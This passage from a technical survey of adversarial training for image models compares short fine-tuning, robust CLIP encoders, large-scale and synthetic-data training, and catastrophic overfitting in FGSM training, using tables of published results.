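| ResNet-50, robust to ℓ2 | 58.7 → 56.7 | 25.0 → 26.7 | 40.5 → 41.0 | 14.0 → 25.4 | 13.5 → 23.1 |

The first ResNet-50 lost 4.9 points of clean accuracy and 2.5 points of ℓ∞ robustness, while its robustness over the union rose from zero to 21.7%. Its ℓ2 robustness more than doubled even though the epoch included no ℓ2 attacks, as the geometric argument predicts. The losses were larger for another ResNet-50, which started with 68.2% clean accuracy and lost 8.1 points of it, along with 7.5 points of ℓ∞ robustness.

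The evaluation was fairly strong. Croce and Hein used two versions of APGD, a form of PGD that sets its own step size. Both are among the four attacks in AutoAttack, and in their earlier work these two attacks alone gave accurate results for adversarially trained networks.

Fine-tuning for three epochs instead of one added little. For the ResNet-50 that was robust to ℓ2, every measure rose by 0.6 to 1.3 points. Union accuracy went from 23.1% to 23.7%, and clean accuracy from 56.7% to 57.4%.

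This single epoch took far more compute than an ordinary one. The ℓ∞ attack used 5 steps and the ℓ1 attack used 15, because finding good ℓ1 changes takes more iterations. By the counting formula, an ℓ∞ epoch takes as much compute as 6 ordinary epochs, and an ℓ1 epoch takes as much as 16. An E-AT epoch took 13.5 hours, compared with 6 hours for ℓ∞ alone and 20 for ℓ1 alone, which suggests that slightly more than half of the batches used the ℓ1 attack. If so, the E-AT epoch took about as much compute as 11 ordinary epochs. An ImageNet epoch also includes many more weight updates than a CIFAR-10 epoch, about 5,000 with batches of 256 images compared with 391.

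On CIFAR-10, one epoch of fine-tuning (391 updates) was enough when the network was already robust to some attacks. It raised a ResNet-50's robust accuracy over the union of threat models from 5.0% to 42.8%, while clean accuracy fell from 88.7% to 84.8%. Three epochs gave 43.4% robust and 86.2% clean accuracy. Other networks gained more from the extra epochs. For a ResNet-18 trained against ℓ1 attacks, clean accuracy fell from 87.1% to 78.9% after one epoch, but only to 83.5% in a three-epoch run.

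On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained with E-AT for 80 epochs from random weights reached 42.4% robust accuracy over the union. Three epochs of fine-tuning nearly matched this, at 42.2%, but only by starting from a network of the same architecture that had already been trained at length against ℓ∞ attacks. Croce and Hein knew of no earlier ImageNet network that was robust over several norms, so there is no similar comparison for the 21.7%.

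A single epoch of fine-tuning can also raise robustness in one norm while lowering it in another. When Croce and Hein fine-tuned XCiT-S on ℓ1 attacks alone, its ℓ1 robustness rose from 2.7% to 33.9%, but its ℓ∞ robustness fell from 41.7% to 25.2% and its clean accuracy from 72.8% to 65.8%. E-AT, which trains on both attacks, gave lower ℓ1 robustness but kept much more of the original ℓ∞ robustness.

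### Starting from an ordinary network

Croce and Hein ran the same fine-tuning on a ResNet-18 that had not been adversarially trained. The table compares its CIFAR-10 results with those of a ResNet-18 that was already robust to ℓ∞ attacks.

| Epochs of fine-tuning | Ordinary start: clean | Ordinary start: union | Robust start: clean | Robust start: union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.4% | 0.0% | 83.7% | 7.7% |
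| 3 | 66.6% | 29.8% | 82.3% | 41.2% |
| 5 | 70.6% | 33.4% | 83.0% | 43.1% |
| 10 | 75.4% | 36.9% | 84.0% | 42.8% |
| 15 | 76.0% | 40.0% | 84.6% | 43.2% |

Three epochs of fine-tuning lowered the ordinary network's clean accuracy by almost 28 points. After fifteen epochs, it was still less accurate on both clean and attacked images than the robust network was after three. Croce and Hein did not test fewer than three epochs on an ordinary network, but the trend gives no reason to expect much from a single one.

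The ordinary training may not have helped. After ten epochs, this network had 37.1% robust accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks. Wong and colleagues reached 45% in ten epochs of PGD-7 from random weights, although they trained theirs to resist only ℓ∞ attacks, and the two networks were tested with different attacks.

Jeddi, Shafiee and Wong (2020), in *A Simple Fine-tuning Is All You Need*, had earlier reported much better results. They trained networks in the ordinary way, then fine-tuned them on PGD examples for ten epochs. Their main change was to the learning rate, which starts small, rises over the first few epochs and then falls quickly. The small start is meant to keep the network from losing what it learned from unaltered images. The quick fall is meant to prevent robust overfitting, in which a network becomes more robust on its training images but less robust on new ones. As evidence, they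 fine-tuned the same network with six schedules that differed only in how long each learning rate lasted. Schedules that held each rate longer gave better robustness on training images but worse results on test images.

| Dataset and budget | Ten epochs of fine-tuning: clean | Ten epochs of fine-tuning: PGD-20 | Full PGD training: clean | Full PGD training: PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 88.2% | 51.7% | 87.3% | 45.8% |
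| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 68.2% | 23.3% | 62% | 20.5% |
| ImageNet, 2/255 | 69.5% | 43.0% | 68.0% | 45.0% |

Gupta and colleagues found that switching to adversarial examples after the learning rate had dropped was too late, but they kept the rate low after the switch. Jeddi and colleagues finished ordinary training and then raised the learning rate again, and their networks adapted to the attacks.

Better ordinary training also led to better robustness. An ImageNet network pretrained with around a billion extra images reached 74.5% clean accuracy and 50.5% accuracy under attack after the same ten epochs of adversarial training. The adversarial stage did not use the extra images, so it didn't require computing attacks on them.

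Three things weaken these results somewhat. The CIFAR-10 baseline is the 2017 figure from Mądry and colleagues, which well-tuned long runs have since beaten. The 486 minutes that Jeddi and colleagues give for their CIFAR-10 run must exclude ordinary training, which alone took about 750 minutes for that type of network. They also tested robustness only with 20-step PGD. Croce and Hein pointed out that this is a single run of a single attack and may miss weaknesses that stronger tests find.

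A weak test cannot explain the whole disagreement, because the networks also differ in clean accuracy, which is measured without an attack. After ten epochs, Jeddi and colleagues' network had about 13 points more clean accuracy than Croce and Hein's. Part of that gap probably comes from Jeddi and colleagues' larger network and easier goal of resisting one norm. But Croce and Hein's robust starting network reached 84.0% with the same architecture and goal as their ordinary one, so the goal alone does not explain the ordinary network's 75.4%. Croce and Hein's fine-tuning began at its highest learning rate, without the gentle start, which may have damaged what the ordinary network had learned. An AutoAttack evaluation of Jeddi and colleagues' networks would show how much of their reported robustness is real.

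### Learning a new task at the same time

In all the experiments above, the network had already been trained on the dataset's classes. People often fine-tune a network to teach it a new task, and then it has to learn the classes and robustness together. Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, using six ordinary pretrained networks and five small datasets of birds, dogs, cars, aircraft and everyday objects. They trained each combination for 50 epochs, with seven attack steps per batch.

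The attacks delayed learning of the new task. Ngnawé and colleagues counted learning as having started once clean accuracy on the new classes passed 5%. Without attacks, it started in the first epoch. With a budget of 4/255, it started around epoch 10 on the everyday objects, around epoch 25 on the cars and after epoch 30 on the aircraft. Longer delays were associated with worse final networks, with a correlation above 90%.

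In all of these cases, a run of one or even five epochs would have ended before learning began. The datasets are small, so each epoch contains few weight updates. On a dataset as large as ImageNet, the delay might last for fewer epochs, but it would still use up part of a short run.

Their remedy, Epsilon-Scheduling, is to begin with ordinary fine-tuning and bring in the attack gradually. The budget in epoch *t* is

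$$\epsilon(t) = \begin{cases} 0 & t < T_1 \\ \epsilon \cdot \dfrac{t - T_1}{T_2 - T_1} & T_1 \le t < T_2 \\ \epsilon & t \ge T_2 \end{cases}$$

with *T*₁ = 12 and *T*₂ = 37 in their main experiments. For the first quarter of the run the network sees unaltered images, over the next half the budget grows steadily, and only the last quarter uses the full budget. The table gives results at 4/255 for ConvNeXt, a convolutional network. Each cell shows clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy, and the last column is for a version of ConvNeXt with robust pretraining.

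| Dataset | Ordinary start, fixed budget | Ordinary start, growing budget | Robust start, fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 7.6% / 4.5% | 78.4% / 38.0% | 78.3% / 62.0% |
| Cars | 69.6% / 43.2% | 88.9% / 57.7% | 86.1% / 68.4% |
| Everyday objects | 83.3% / 61.5% | 89.4% / 61.5% | 85.2% / 67.1% |

On the aircraft dataset, the schedule turned a useless network into one with the same clean accuracy as the robust starting point, but a 24-point gap in robustness remained. At 4/255, the schedule gave higher clean accuracy in all 30 combinations, but the fixed budget gave higher robust accuracy in nine of them. At 8/255, where the fixed budget mostly failed, the schedule gave higher robust accuracy in 28 of the 30. The robustness figures come from one attack, ten-step APGD.

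Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that near an ordinary pretrained network, reducing the loss on clean images and reducing the loss on attacked images require opposing weight changes. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the clean loss but raised the adversarial loss. With a fixed budget, the network made little progress on either for about 20 epochs. With the schedule, it learned the task first, then reduced the adversarial loss while giving up little clean accuracy.

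The gradual increase in the attack budget matters as well as the delay. When they switched straight from no attack to the full budget, accuracy fell to its initial level and did not recover, unless the switch came early. Gupta and colleagues made a similar switch on CIFAR-10 without this problem, but their networks had started from random weights and were still training at a high learning rate. For a pretrained network on a new task, the safe method needs ordinary training, a slow increase in the budget and some time at the full budget. All three seem unlikely to fit into one epoch of a small dataset.

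### One attack step instead of seven

All of this fine-tuning used multi-step attacks. Another way to save compute is to keep the same number of epochs but use a weaker attack. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (Zhao and Bagchi, 2025) compared plain FGSM with PGD-7 when fine-tuning two transformers on five datasets, including CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Both transformers had already been trained for robustness on ImageNet.

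For Swin, one of the two transformers, using FGSM instead of PGD lowered robust accuracy by an average of 0.39 points at a budget of 4/255 and 1.39 points at 8/255. It raised clean accuracy by 0.35 and 1.21 points. FGSM took a quarter of the time, 195 minutes on CIFAR-10 compared with 792, as the counting formula predicts. These averages cover four ways of fine-tuning, from updating every weight to updating only the last layer. Updating fewer weights saved much less time than switching to FGSM, because most of the computation goes into the attack. Training only Swin's last layer took 12 hours with PGD-7 and 43 minutes with ordinary training.

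The networks also remained robust under AutoAttack, which Zhao and Bagchi ran on 1,000 images from each of two datasets. At 8/255, average accuracy on dog photographs was 26.4% after fine-tuning with PGD and 25.9% with FGSM. On flowers it was 41.5% and 41.1%. The random start that Wong and colleagues needed for FGSM training from scratch made almost no difference here.

All of these runs lasted 40 epochs. Forty epochs of FGSM take as much compute as 80 ordinary epochs, or ten times as much as one epoch of PGD-7. The study gives good evidence that fine-tuning can produce a robust network without a multi-step attack, but no evidence that fewer epochs would be enough.

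Plain FGSM training appears to be safe at these budgets because the network is already robust when it starts. A ResNet-50 that Zhao and Bagchi trained from scratch with FGSM at 8/255 ended with almost no robustness to PGD. But when they updated all the weights of Swin at 16/255, FGSM training collapsed in the same way and finished 10 points behind PGD training. When they trained only the last layer, it did not collapse even at 32/255, probably because the rest of the network could not change.

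They also tried robust linear initialization, which trains the last layer adversarially before updating the whole network. On the dog photographs at 4/255, it raised robust accuracy from about 40% to about 65%. A pretrained network gets a new, random last layer for each task, so part of the difficulty of fine-tuning may come from updating the whole network while that layer is still random.

### Robust versions of CLIP

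The shortest successful runs from an ordinary starting point use CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million image-caption pairs. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, and each produces a list of numbers called an embedding. To classify an image, CLIP compares the image's embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest. This lets it sort images into classes it wasn't trained on, which is called zero-shot classification. Without a defence, tiny changes chosen by an attacker make it misclassify almost every image.

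The first method for making CLIP robust was TeCoA, which Mao and colleagues published in 2023. It fine-tunes the image encoder on attacked images so that each image's embedding stays closest to the text embedding for the correct class, and it leaves the text encoder fixed. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) describes two problems with this method. TeCoA trains only on ImageNet class names, so it can distort embeddings that matter for other classes. It also uses only the direction of each embedding, although other systems built on CLIP depend on its length too.

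Their own method, FARE, uses no class names or labels. It trains the new encoder φ so that even the worst permitted alteration *z* of an image *x* gives nearly the same embedding that the original encoder gave for the unaltered image:

$$L(\phi, x) = \max_{\|z - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \|\phi(z) - \phi_{\text{orig}}(x)\|_2^2$$

If this loss is small, the new encoder is robust and agrees with the old one on clean images. It can then replace the old encoder in a larger system without retraining the rest.

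Schlarmann and colleagues trained FARE, and their own version of TeCoA, for two epochs on ImageNet with ten attack steps. They put the compute at about 0.2% of that used for CLIP's original training, and counting passes gives the same figure. Two epochs of 1.28 million images with 11 passes each make 28 million passes, while CLIP's 32 epochs of 400 million images make 12.8 billion. But two epochs of ImageNet include as many images as about 51 epochs of CIFAR-10.

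LLaVA is a model that describes images and answers questions about them, using CLIP as its image encoder. With the original CLIP encoder, its average score over four tasks was 76.2 on clean images and 2.3 under attack at 2/255. With FARE trained at 2/255, the scores were 71.1 and 33.2, and with TeCoA trained at 2/255 they were 61.6 and 28.3. Only the encoders trained at 4/255 fully resisted attacks meant to make LLaVA produce text of the attacker's choice, and training FARE at 4/255 lowered the clean score to 65.0. A robust image encoder doesn't protect against attacks through text, which call for adversarial fine-tuning of the language model itself.

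FARE succeeded in two epochs, whereas Ngnawé and colleagues observed long delays, even though two of their six networks were also versions of CLIP. FARE probably needs less time because it has no new task to learn. It starts with exactly the embeddings it should produce on clean images, and it has no random last layer. It also uses a smaller budget (2/255) and a much larger dataset.

The main drawback is lower accuracy on other datasets. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Guan and Zhang, 2026) compared several methods on the same version of CLIP, fine-tuned on ImageNet at 2/255 and tested on ImageNet and 15 other datasets. PMG-AFT, in the table, adds a term to TeCoA's loss function that keeps predictions close to those of the original CLIP. QT-AFT combines FARE's approach with detailed image captions. TRAG is the paper's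 own method.

| Method | Clean, average of 16 | Robust, average of 16 | Clean, ImageNet | Clean, food photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 65.6% | 0.4% | 61.9% | 83.5% |
| TeCoA | 49.2% | 26.3% | 55.7% | 41.8% |
| PMG-AFT | 54.1% | 32.0% | 61.2% | 52.5% |
| FARE | 57.1% | 29.3% | 56.9% | 64.7% |
| QT-AFT | 56.1% | 29.9% | 55.1% | 62.1% |
| TRAG | 59.6% | 35.1% | 71.2% | 62.8% |

On the 15 datasets other than ImageNet, TeCoA lost about 17 points of clean accuracy on average, FARE about 9 and TRAG about 7. TeCoA halved accuracy on food photographs but lowered ImageNet accuracy by only 6 points. Under attack, even TRAG's accuracy ranged from 81.0% on STL10, a set of ten everyday classes, to 3.5% on a dataset of aircraft types.

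Newer methods differ mostly in what they are designed to preserve from the original model. Cui and colleagues point out that FARE penalises all changes to an embedding equally, even those that don't affect the meaning, while PMG-AFT penalises only changes that would alter a choice between the class names used in training. TRAG slightly changes the class names as the text encoder receives them, records how the text embeddings move, and penalises changes to image embeddings mainly in those directions. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) follows CLIP's original training recipe during the adversarial stage, and *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) uses richer text descriptions to create the attacks.

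The robustness figures for CLIP depend heavily on who measured them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced PMG-AFT in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* and trained it for ten epochs on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. In their tests with ten-step PGD at 1/255, TeCoA averaged 27.0% robust accuracy over 16 datasets and PMG-AFT averaged 32.0%. Under AutoAttack, these averages fell to 10.3% and 17.9%. The PGD attack was evidently weak, since the original, undefended CLIP kept 42.2% accuracy under it on CIFAR-10.

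*Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports an average of 26.6% for TeCoA under AutoAttack, at the same budget and also over 16 datasets. That is 16 points higher than Wang and colleagues measured for TeCoA, a gap twice as large as the one they found between TeCoA and PMG-AFT.

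## Is one pass enough when the dataset is very large?

One pass over 300 million different images can train a highly robust CIFAR-10 network from scratch. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) did this with synthetic images in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, and their network reached 71.7% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. That is 18 points higher than the well-tuned long run by Leslie Rice and colleagues, though the networks differ. The result is evidence that a network can become robust without seeing any image twice, but this single pass took far more compute than the CIFAR-10 runs described so far.

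### Counting images instead of epochs

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, ImageNet has 1.28 million, and the largest web datasets have more than a billion. One pass over a billion images processes as many images as about 780 passes over ImageNet or 20,000 passes over CIFAR-10. The number of epochs is therefore a poor measure of training compute unless the datasets are the same size.

The total number of images processed, counting repeats, and the number of distinct images are more useful numbers. The total determines the compute for a given network and attack, and the number of distinct images limits how much the network can learn from them. Dividing the total by the number of distinct images gives the average number of times the network trains on each image. The short schedules on CIFAR-10 reduce the total, whereas training on very large datasets keeps the total high and reduces the repeats.

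### Why robustness needs more distinct images

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that robust learning can need many more examples than ordinary learning. Their main model has two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, and each example *x* is a list of *d* numbers:

$$x \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\theta^*,\, \sigma^2 I), \qquad \|\theta^*\|_2 = \sqrt{d}, \qquad \sigma \propto d^{1/4}$$

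The class averages are θ* and −θ*, whose entries typically have size 1. Each entry of an example also contains random noise of size σ, which is larger than the signal when *d* is large.

A single labelled example is enough for ordinary classification. If the classifier uses *y* × *x* as its weights, its error is at most 1% with high probability, because the signal adds up over all *d* entries while the noise mostly cancels.

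An attacker can exploit the noise in the weights. Weights copied from one example have a typical size of σ, so an FGSM step on all *d* entries can lower the classifier's score by about ε × σ × *d*, while the signal contributes only about *d*. Averaging *n* examples shrinks the noise in each weight to σ/√*n*. The signal then outweighs the attack once εσ/√*n* falls below about 1, which requires

$$n \gtrsim \epsilon^2 \sigma^2 \propto \epsilon^2 \sqrt{d}$$

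In outline, Schmidt and colleagues proved that a number of examples proportional to ε²√*d* is enough for budgets up to 1/4. They also proved that no learning algorithm can succeed with many fewer, since their lower bound is smaller only by a factor of log *d* and a constant.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, whose square root is about 55. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528, whose square root is about 388. At the same ε, the number of examples that guarantees robustness in this model is therefore about seven times as large for the larger image, while one example is enough for ordinary classification of either. The constants are unspecified, so 55 and 388 are not estimates of how many photographs a real network needs.

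The result also depends on the kind of data. In a second model, every entry is +1 or −1, so rounding each entry undoes any attack with a budget below 1, and one example is enough again. MNIST digits are almost black and white, and a similar thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of images that MNIST networks needed for robustness. The layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

Experiments on photographs agree with the main theorem. Schmidt and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network against attacks. It fitted its training images almost perfectly but reached only 47% robust accuracy on test images. On SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer training images than robust accuracy did. The theorem concerns the number of independent examples, which further passes over the same photographs do not increase. On small datasets,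 further passes eventually cause robust overfitting.

### One pass over synthetic images

CIFAR-10 has too few real photographs to test this idea, so Bartoldson and colleagues took 100 million images from each of three image generators. They trained on these with ten-step PGD and TRADES, a loss that adds a penalty for changes in the prediction under attack to the error on the clean image. They used each image once, though the data loader may have repeated a small share to fill its batches, and they used no original CIFAR-10 photographs. The network's clean accuracy was 93.27%. In 2023, a group led by Zekai Wang had reached 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack by mixing synthetic images with repeated real ones.

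Repeating some images does not seem to matter much. Some training jobs in the same study stopped and restarted, so they drew some images twice, and Bartoldson and colleagues found no notable effect on the results. Their most robust network, which reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, processed 500 million images drawn from 300 million distinct synthetic ones and the 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. One in eight of the images processed was a real photograph, so each photograph appeared about 1,250 times.

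Synthetic images are also not independent examples in the theorem's sense, because the generators learned from CIFAR-10's photographs. In *Rethinking RobustBench*, Pan, Tang and colleagues raise a related concern that large synthetic training sets may resemble the test images so closely that they inflate scores on the standard robustness leaderboard. If so, part of the improvement on CIFAR-10 would not carry over to photographs from elsewhere.

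### AdvXL

The largest runs on real images come from Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*. Their method, AdvXL, does most of the training in a cheap form:

1. Shrink the images to 112 by 112 pixels or less. At 112 pixels, a vision transformer processes a quarter as many patches as at the usual 224.
2. Train for most of the run on these small images, with an attack of only one or two steps.
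3. Switch to 224-pixel images and three-step attacks for a much shorter second stage.
4. For the largest networks, add a brief final stage at 336 pixels.

Web images have captions instead of class labels, so the network learns to match each attacked image to its caption, using the text encoder of an earlier CLIP-style model.

Wang, Li and colleagues tested the shortcuts separately on ImageNet. Using 112-pixel images in the first stage cut compute by 75% and lowered robust accuracy from 54.5% to 52.5%. Using one attack step instead of three in that stage halved the compute and left robust accuracy at 52.5%. Without the stronger second stage, robust accuracy was only 39.3%.

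AdvXL therefore saves compute by using fewer attack steps and smaller images, not fewer epochs. The table shows the first stage of each run, with the number of passes calculated from the dataset sizes. Robust accuracy is measured on the finished network under 20-step PGD at 4/255, and compute is relative to the first row.

| First-stage data | Distinct images | Images processed | Passes | Network | Robust accuracy | Compute |
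|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.28 million | 256 million | 200 | ViT-L | 54.7% | 1 |
| ImageNet-21K | 13 million | 256 million | 20 | ViT-L | 56.1% | 1 |
| ImageNet-21K | 13 million | 789 million | 61 | ViT-L | 58.3% | 2 |
| LAION-400M | 400 million | 2.56 billion | 6 | ViT-L | 62.2% | 5 |
| DataComp-1B | 1.3 billion | 5.12 billion | 4 | ViT-H | 68.2% | 23 |

None of these is a single-epoch run. Even on DataComp-1B, the network saw each image about four times on average, processing as many images in total as 4,000 passes over ImageNet would. The second stage processed another 38.4 million images, apparently all from ImageNet, which would be 30 passes over that dataset.

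The first two rows are the best evidence on the effect of repeating images, because they use the same network, number of images processed and compute. Replacing 200 passes over ImageNet with 20 passes over a dataset ten times as large raised robust accuracy by 1.4 points and clean accuracy by 1.0. The gain is real but small compared with the 13.5-point difference between the first and last rows, most of which came with a longer run, a larger network or both.

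AdvXL's largest network, with a billion parameters, reached 83.9% clean accuracy and 71.0% under AutoAttack at 4/255. The previous best robust accuracy was 59.6%, from a network trained with about a twelfth of the compute. Wang, Li and colleagues estimate that training AdvXL's network with full-size images and strong attacks throughout would have taken about 20 times as much compute as they used.

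Generated images can also replace web photographs. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, reached 71.54% accuracy under AutoAttack on ImageNet, about half a point above AdvXL. Even with a large supply of synthetic images, the loss oscillated during training, which led to overfitting to the adversarial examples, and they had to develop strategies to limit it.

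### Large-scale training compared with short fine-tuning

The two-epoch versions of CLIP can be compared with one trained for much longer. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a CLIP image encoder against attacks from the start, on 5.76 billion images from DataComp-1B over three stages. That is about 2,250 times as many attacked images as in two epochs of ImageNet. The run took about a week on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips.

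| Model | Clean, ImageNet | Robust, ImageNet | Clean, cars | Robust, cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.6% | 0% | 79.4% | 0% |
| TeCoA, fine-tuned at 4/255 | 74.9% | 42.5% | 37.8% | 8.5% |
| FARE, fine-tuned at 4/255 | 70.8% | 35.4% | 63.8% | 12.7% |
| Trained against attacks from the start | 74.8% | 60.0% | 91.7% | 88.0% |

The robust accuracy figures come from two strong attacks at 4/255 on 1,000 images per dataset. The fine-tuned models did fairly well on ImageNet, which supplied their adversarial training images, but had little robustness on photographs of cars. Wang, Xie and colleagues suspect that the short fine-tuning overfits to ImageNet. Their own network is larger and takes larger images, which may explain part of the gap. But on a set of satellite images, their network had only 5.0% robust accuracy, compared with 11.1% for FARE.

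The original CLIP had no robustness on either dataset despite its 400 million training images, so a huge dataset is not a substitute for adversarial training. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* gives similar evidence from 36 vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Ten times more data lowered the success rate of attacks by only about 3.2% on average. Those attacks were fairly mild, such as random noise and masks, and did not use the network's gradient.

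### Dividing compute between network and data

A fixed compute budget can pay for a larger network or for more images. To find the best split, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images, showing each image about once. They then fitted a formula for the loss on attacked test images:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{B}{D^{0.23}} + E$$

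*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training images. *A* is a constant, while *B* and *E* depend on the quality of the images. Doubling *D* shrinks the middle term by about 15%, and doubling *N* shrinks the first term by nearly the same percentage. The best use of ten times more compute is therefore to make both the network and the dataset roughly three times larger.

That advice holds only for good images. In another version of the analysis, with a poor generator, most of the extra compute went into the network because more images added little. The analysis with good images showed that the 2023 record holder's network was too large and its dataset too small. A network with less than a third as many parameters, trained on more images with the same compute, scored 71.59% under AutoAttack, about a point higher than the record holder.

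Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, found much smaller returns. They trained 320 CIFAR-10 networks for 100 or 400 epochs, varying the network size, loss function and number of attack steps. The best AutoAttack accuracy grew as compute to the power of 0.01, so ten times more compute would raise accuracy from 58% to only about 59.4%. No run used more than a million synthetic images, so extra compute went mostly into larger networks, stronger attacks and repeated passes over the same data. Accuracy rose faster with compute in the runs that used synthetic data. They also reached only 59.92% with a published recipe reported to give 63.58%, so their implementation may explain part of the shortfall.

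In the formula of Bartoldson and colleagues, robust accuracy levels off at about 90% even with unlimited, perfect images. Three members of their team looked at the altered images that had fooled the best network and often chose the wrong class too, because some attacks had changed what the image showed. Getting close to 90% would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips available in 2024.

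*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reports similar measurements for language models that classify spam. The models train in rounds of one epoch each, but an epoch is only 1,000 examples, and a full run takes 5 to 60 rounds depending on the model's size. The compute needed to push a strong attack's success rate below 10% grew roughly as model size to the power of 0.6, so a model ten times larger needed about four times as much compute.

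### What one pass costs

Bartoldson and colleagues measured training compute in forward passes. An ordinary training step takes the equivalent of 3, one for the forward pass and two for the backward pass. Their adversarial step takes 27. The ten attack steps use 20, because each needs a forward pass and a gradient for the pixels alone, which takes half the compute of a full backward pass. Another forward pass computes the clean predictions the attack needs, and the weight update uses 6 because it trains on both the clean and the attacked image.

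Each image therefore takes nine times as much compute as in ordinary training, and one pass over 300 million images takes the same compute as 54,000 ordinary CIFAR-10 epochs. The ten-epoch PGD-7 run by Wong and colleagues took the same compute as 80 such epochs, on a smaller network. By this count, the single-epoch run took several hundred times as much compute.

One pass over a smaller dataset might still be worthwhile. For a network of 79 million parameters and images from the best generator, the fitted formula predicts about 71% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack after one pass over 300 million images, and about 61% after one pass over 5 million. Five million images equal 100 CIFAR-10 epochs, about half the length of Mądry and colleagues' run. For 500,000 images, as many as Wong and colleagues processed in ten epochs, the formula predicts about 50%, but this is an extrapolation because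 it was fitted to datasets of at least 5 million images.

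## Why does cheap training sometimes collapse without warning?

Adversarial training with a one-step attack can lose nearly all its robustness within a single epoch, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. It happens when the one-step attack stops finding harmful changes, even though many still exist inside the perturbation budget. The network then trains on almost harmless images. Its accuracy on the attacked training images rises, so the failure shows up only when the network is tested with a multi-step attack such as PGD. The risk comes from using fewer attack steps, not fewer epochs, but the length of the run affects whether the collapse happens before training ends.

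### How one step can miss the worst change

An invented example with a single input number shows how FGSM can miss the worst change when the loss is not linear across the budget. Let *d* be the change to that number, let the budget be 1, and let the loss be

$$L(d) = 4\,|d|\,(1-|d|)$$

The loss is 0 at *d* = 0, rises to its maximum of 1 at *d* = 0.5, and falls back to 0 at the edge of the budget. Negative changes give the same curve.

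| Start | Attack | End point | Loss there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | one step of 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.7 | one step of 1 | −0.3 | 0.84 |
| 0.1 | one step of 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | two steps of 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.96 |

At 0.1 the loss is rising, so FGSM adds 1. This step overshoots the peak and lands at 1.1, and clipping then moves the point back to 1, where the loss is 0. At 0.7 the loss is falling, so FGSM subtracts 1 and lands at −0.3, where the loss is 0.84.

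A random start therefore helps some of the time. If every start from −1 to 1 is equally likely, half of them lead to the edge, where the loss is 0, and the other half give an average loss of about 0.67, so the overall average is about 0.33. Halving the step to 0.5 doubles that average, because the starts that used to end at the edge now stop short of it.

Training can push a network towards a loss of this shape. Each weight update lowers the loss at the point where the attack landed but does nothing to keep it low between that point and the original image. Once the loss is low at the attacked point and high in between, FGSM no longer finds errors, and the network has almost no harmful examples left to learn from.

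### The failed runs that gave the problem its name

Wong and colleagues came across the failure in their own 30-epoch CIFAR-10 runs, all with a budget of 8/255:

| FGSM run | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-50) |
|---|---|---|
| Random start, step 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.06% |
| Zero start, step 8/255 | 85.2% | 0.00% |
| Zero start, stopped early | 71.1% | 38.86% |
| Random start, step 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.00% |
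| Random start, step 16/255, stopped early | 70.9% | 40.38% |

The two collapsed networks had the highest clean accuracy of the five, so clean accuracy alone would not have revealed the collapse. Wong and colleagues instead attacked one batch of training images with five-step PGD at the end of each epoch and stopped training when accuracy on that batch suddenly dropped. The stopped runs took roughly two thirds to three quarters as long as the full ones. They kept most of their robustness, but their clean accuracy was about 13 points below the healthy run's, probably because the learning rate had not yet come down.

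Unlike robust overfitting, which lowers robustness only on test images, a collapse reduces robust accuracy to 0% on the training images too.

### Loss of local linearity

The first detailed explanation came from Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*. FGSM relies on the gradient pointing the same way throughout the budget, so they measured how far that was true during training. Their measure, gradient alignment, compares the gradient at an image with the gradient at a randomly altered copy:

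$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y,\eta}\left[\cos\left(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\right)\right]$$

Here η is a random change within the budget. A value of 1 means the two gradients point in the same direction, and a value near 0 means they are almost unrelated.

A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs with plain FGSM at 8/255 collapsed around epoch 23. Until then, FGSM worked well, and the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% higher than under FGSM. In the collapse, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within the same epoch.

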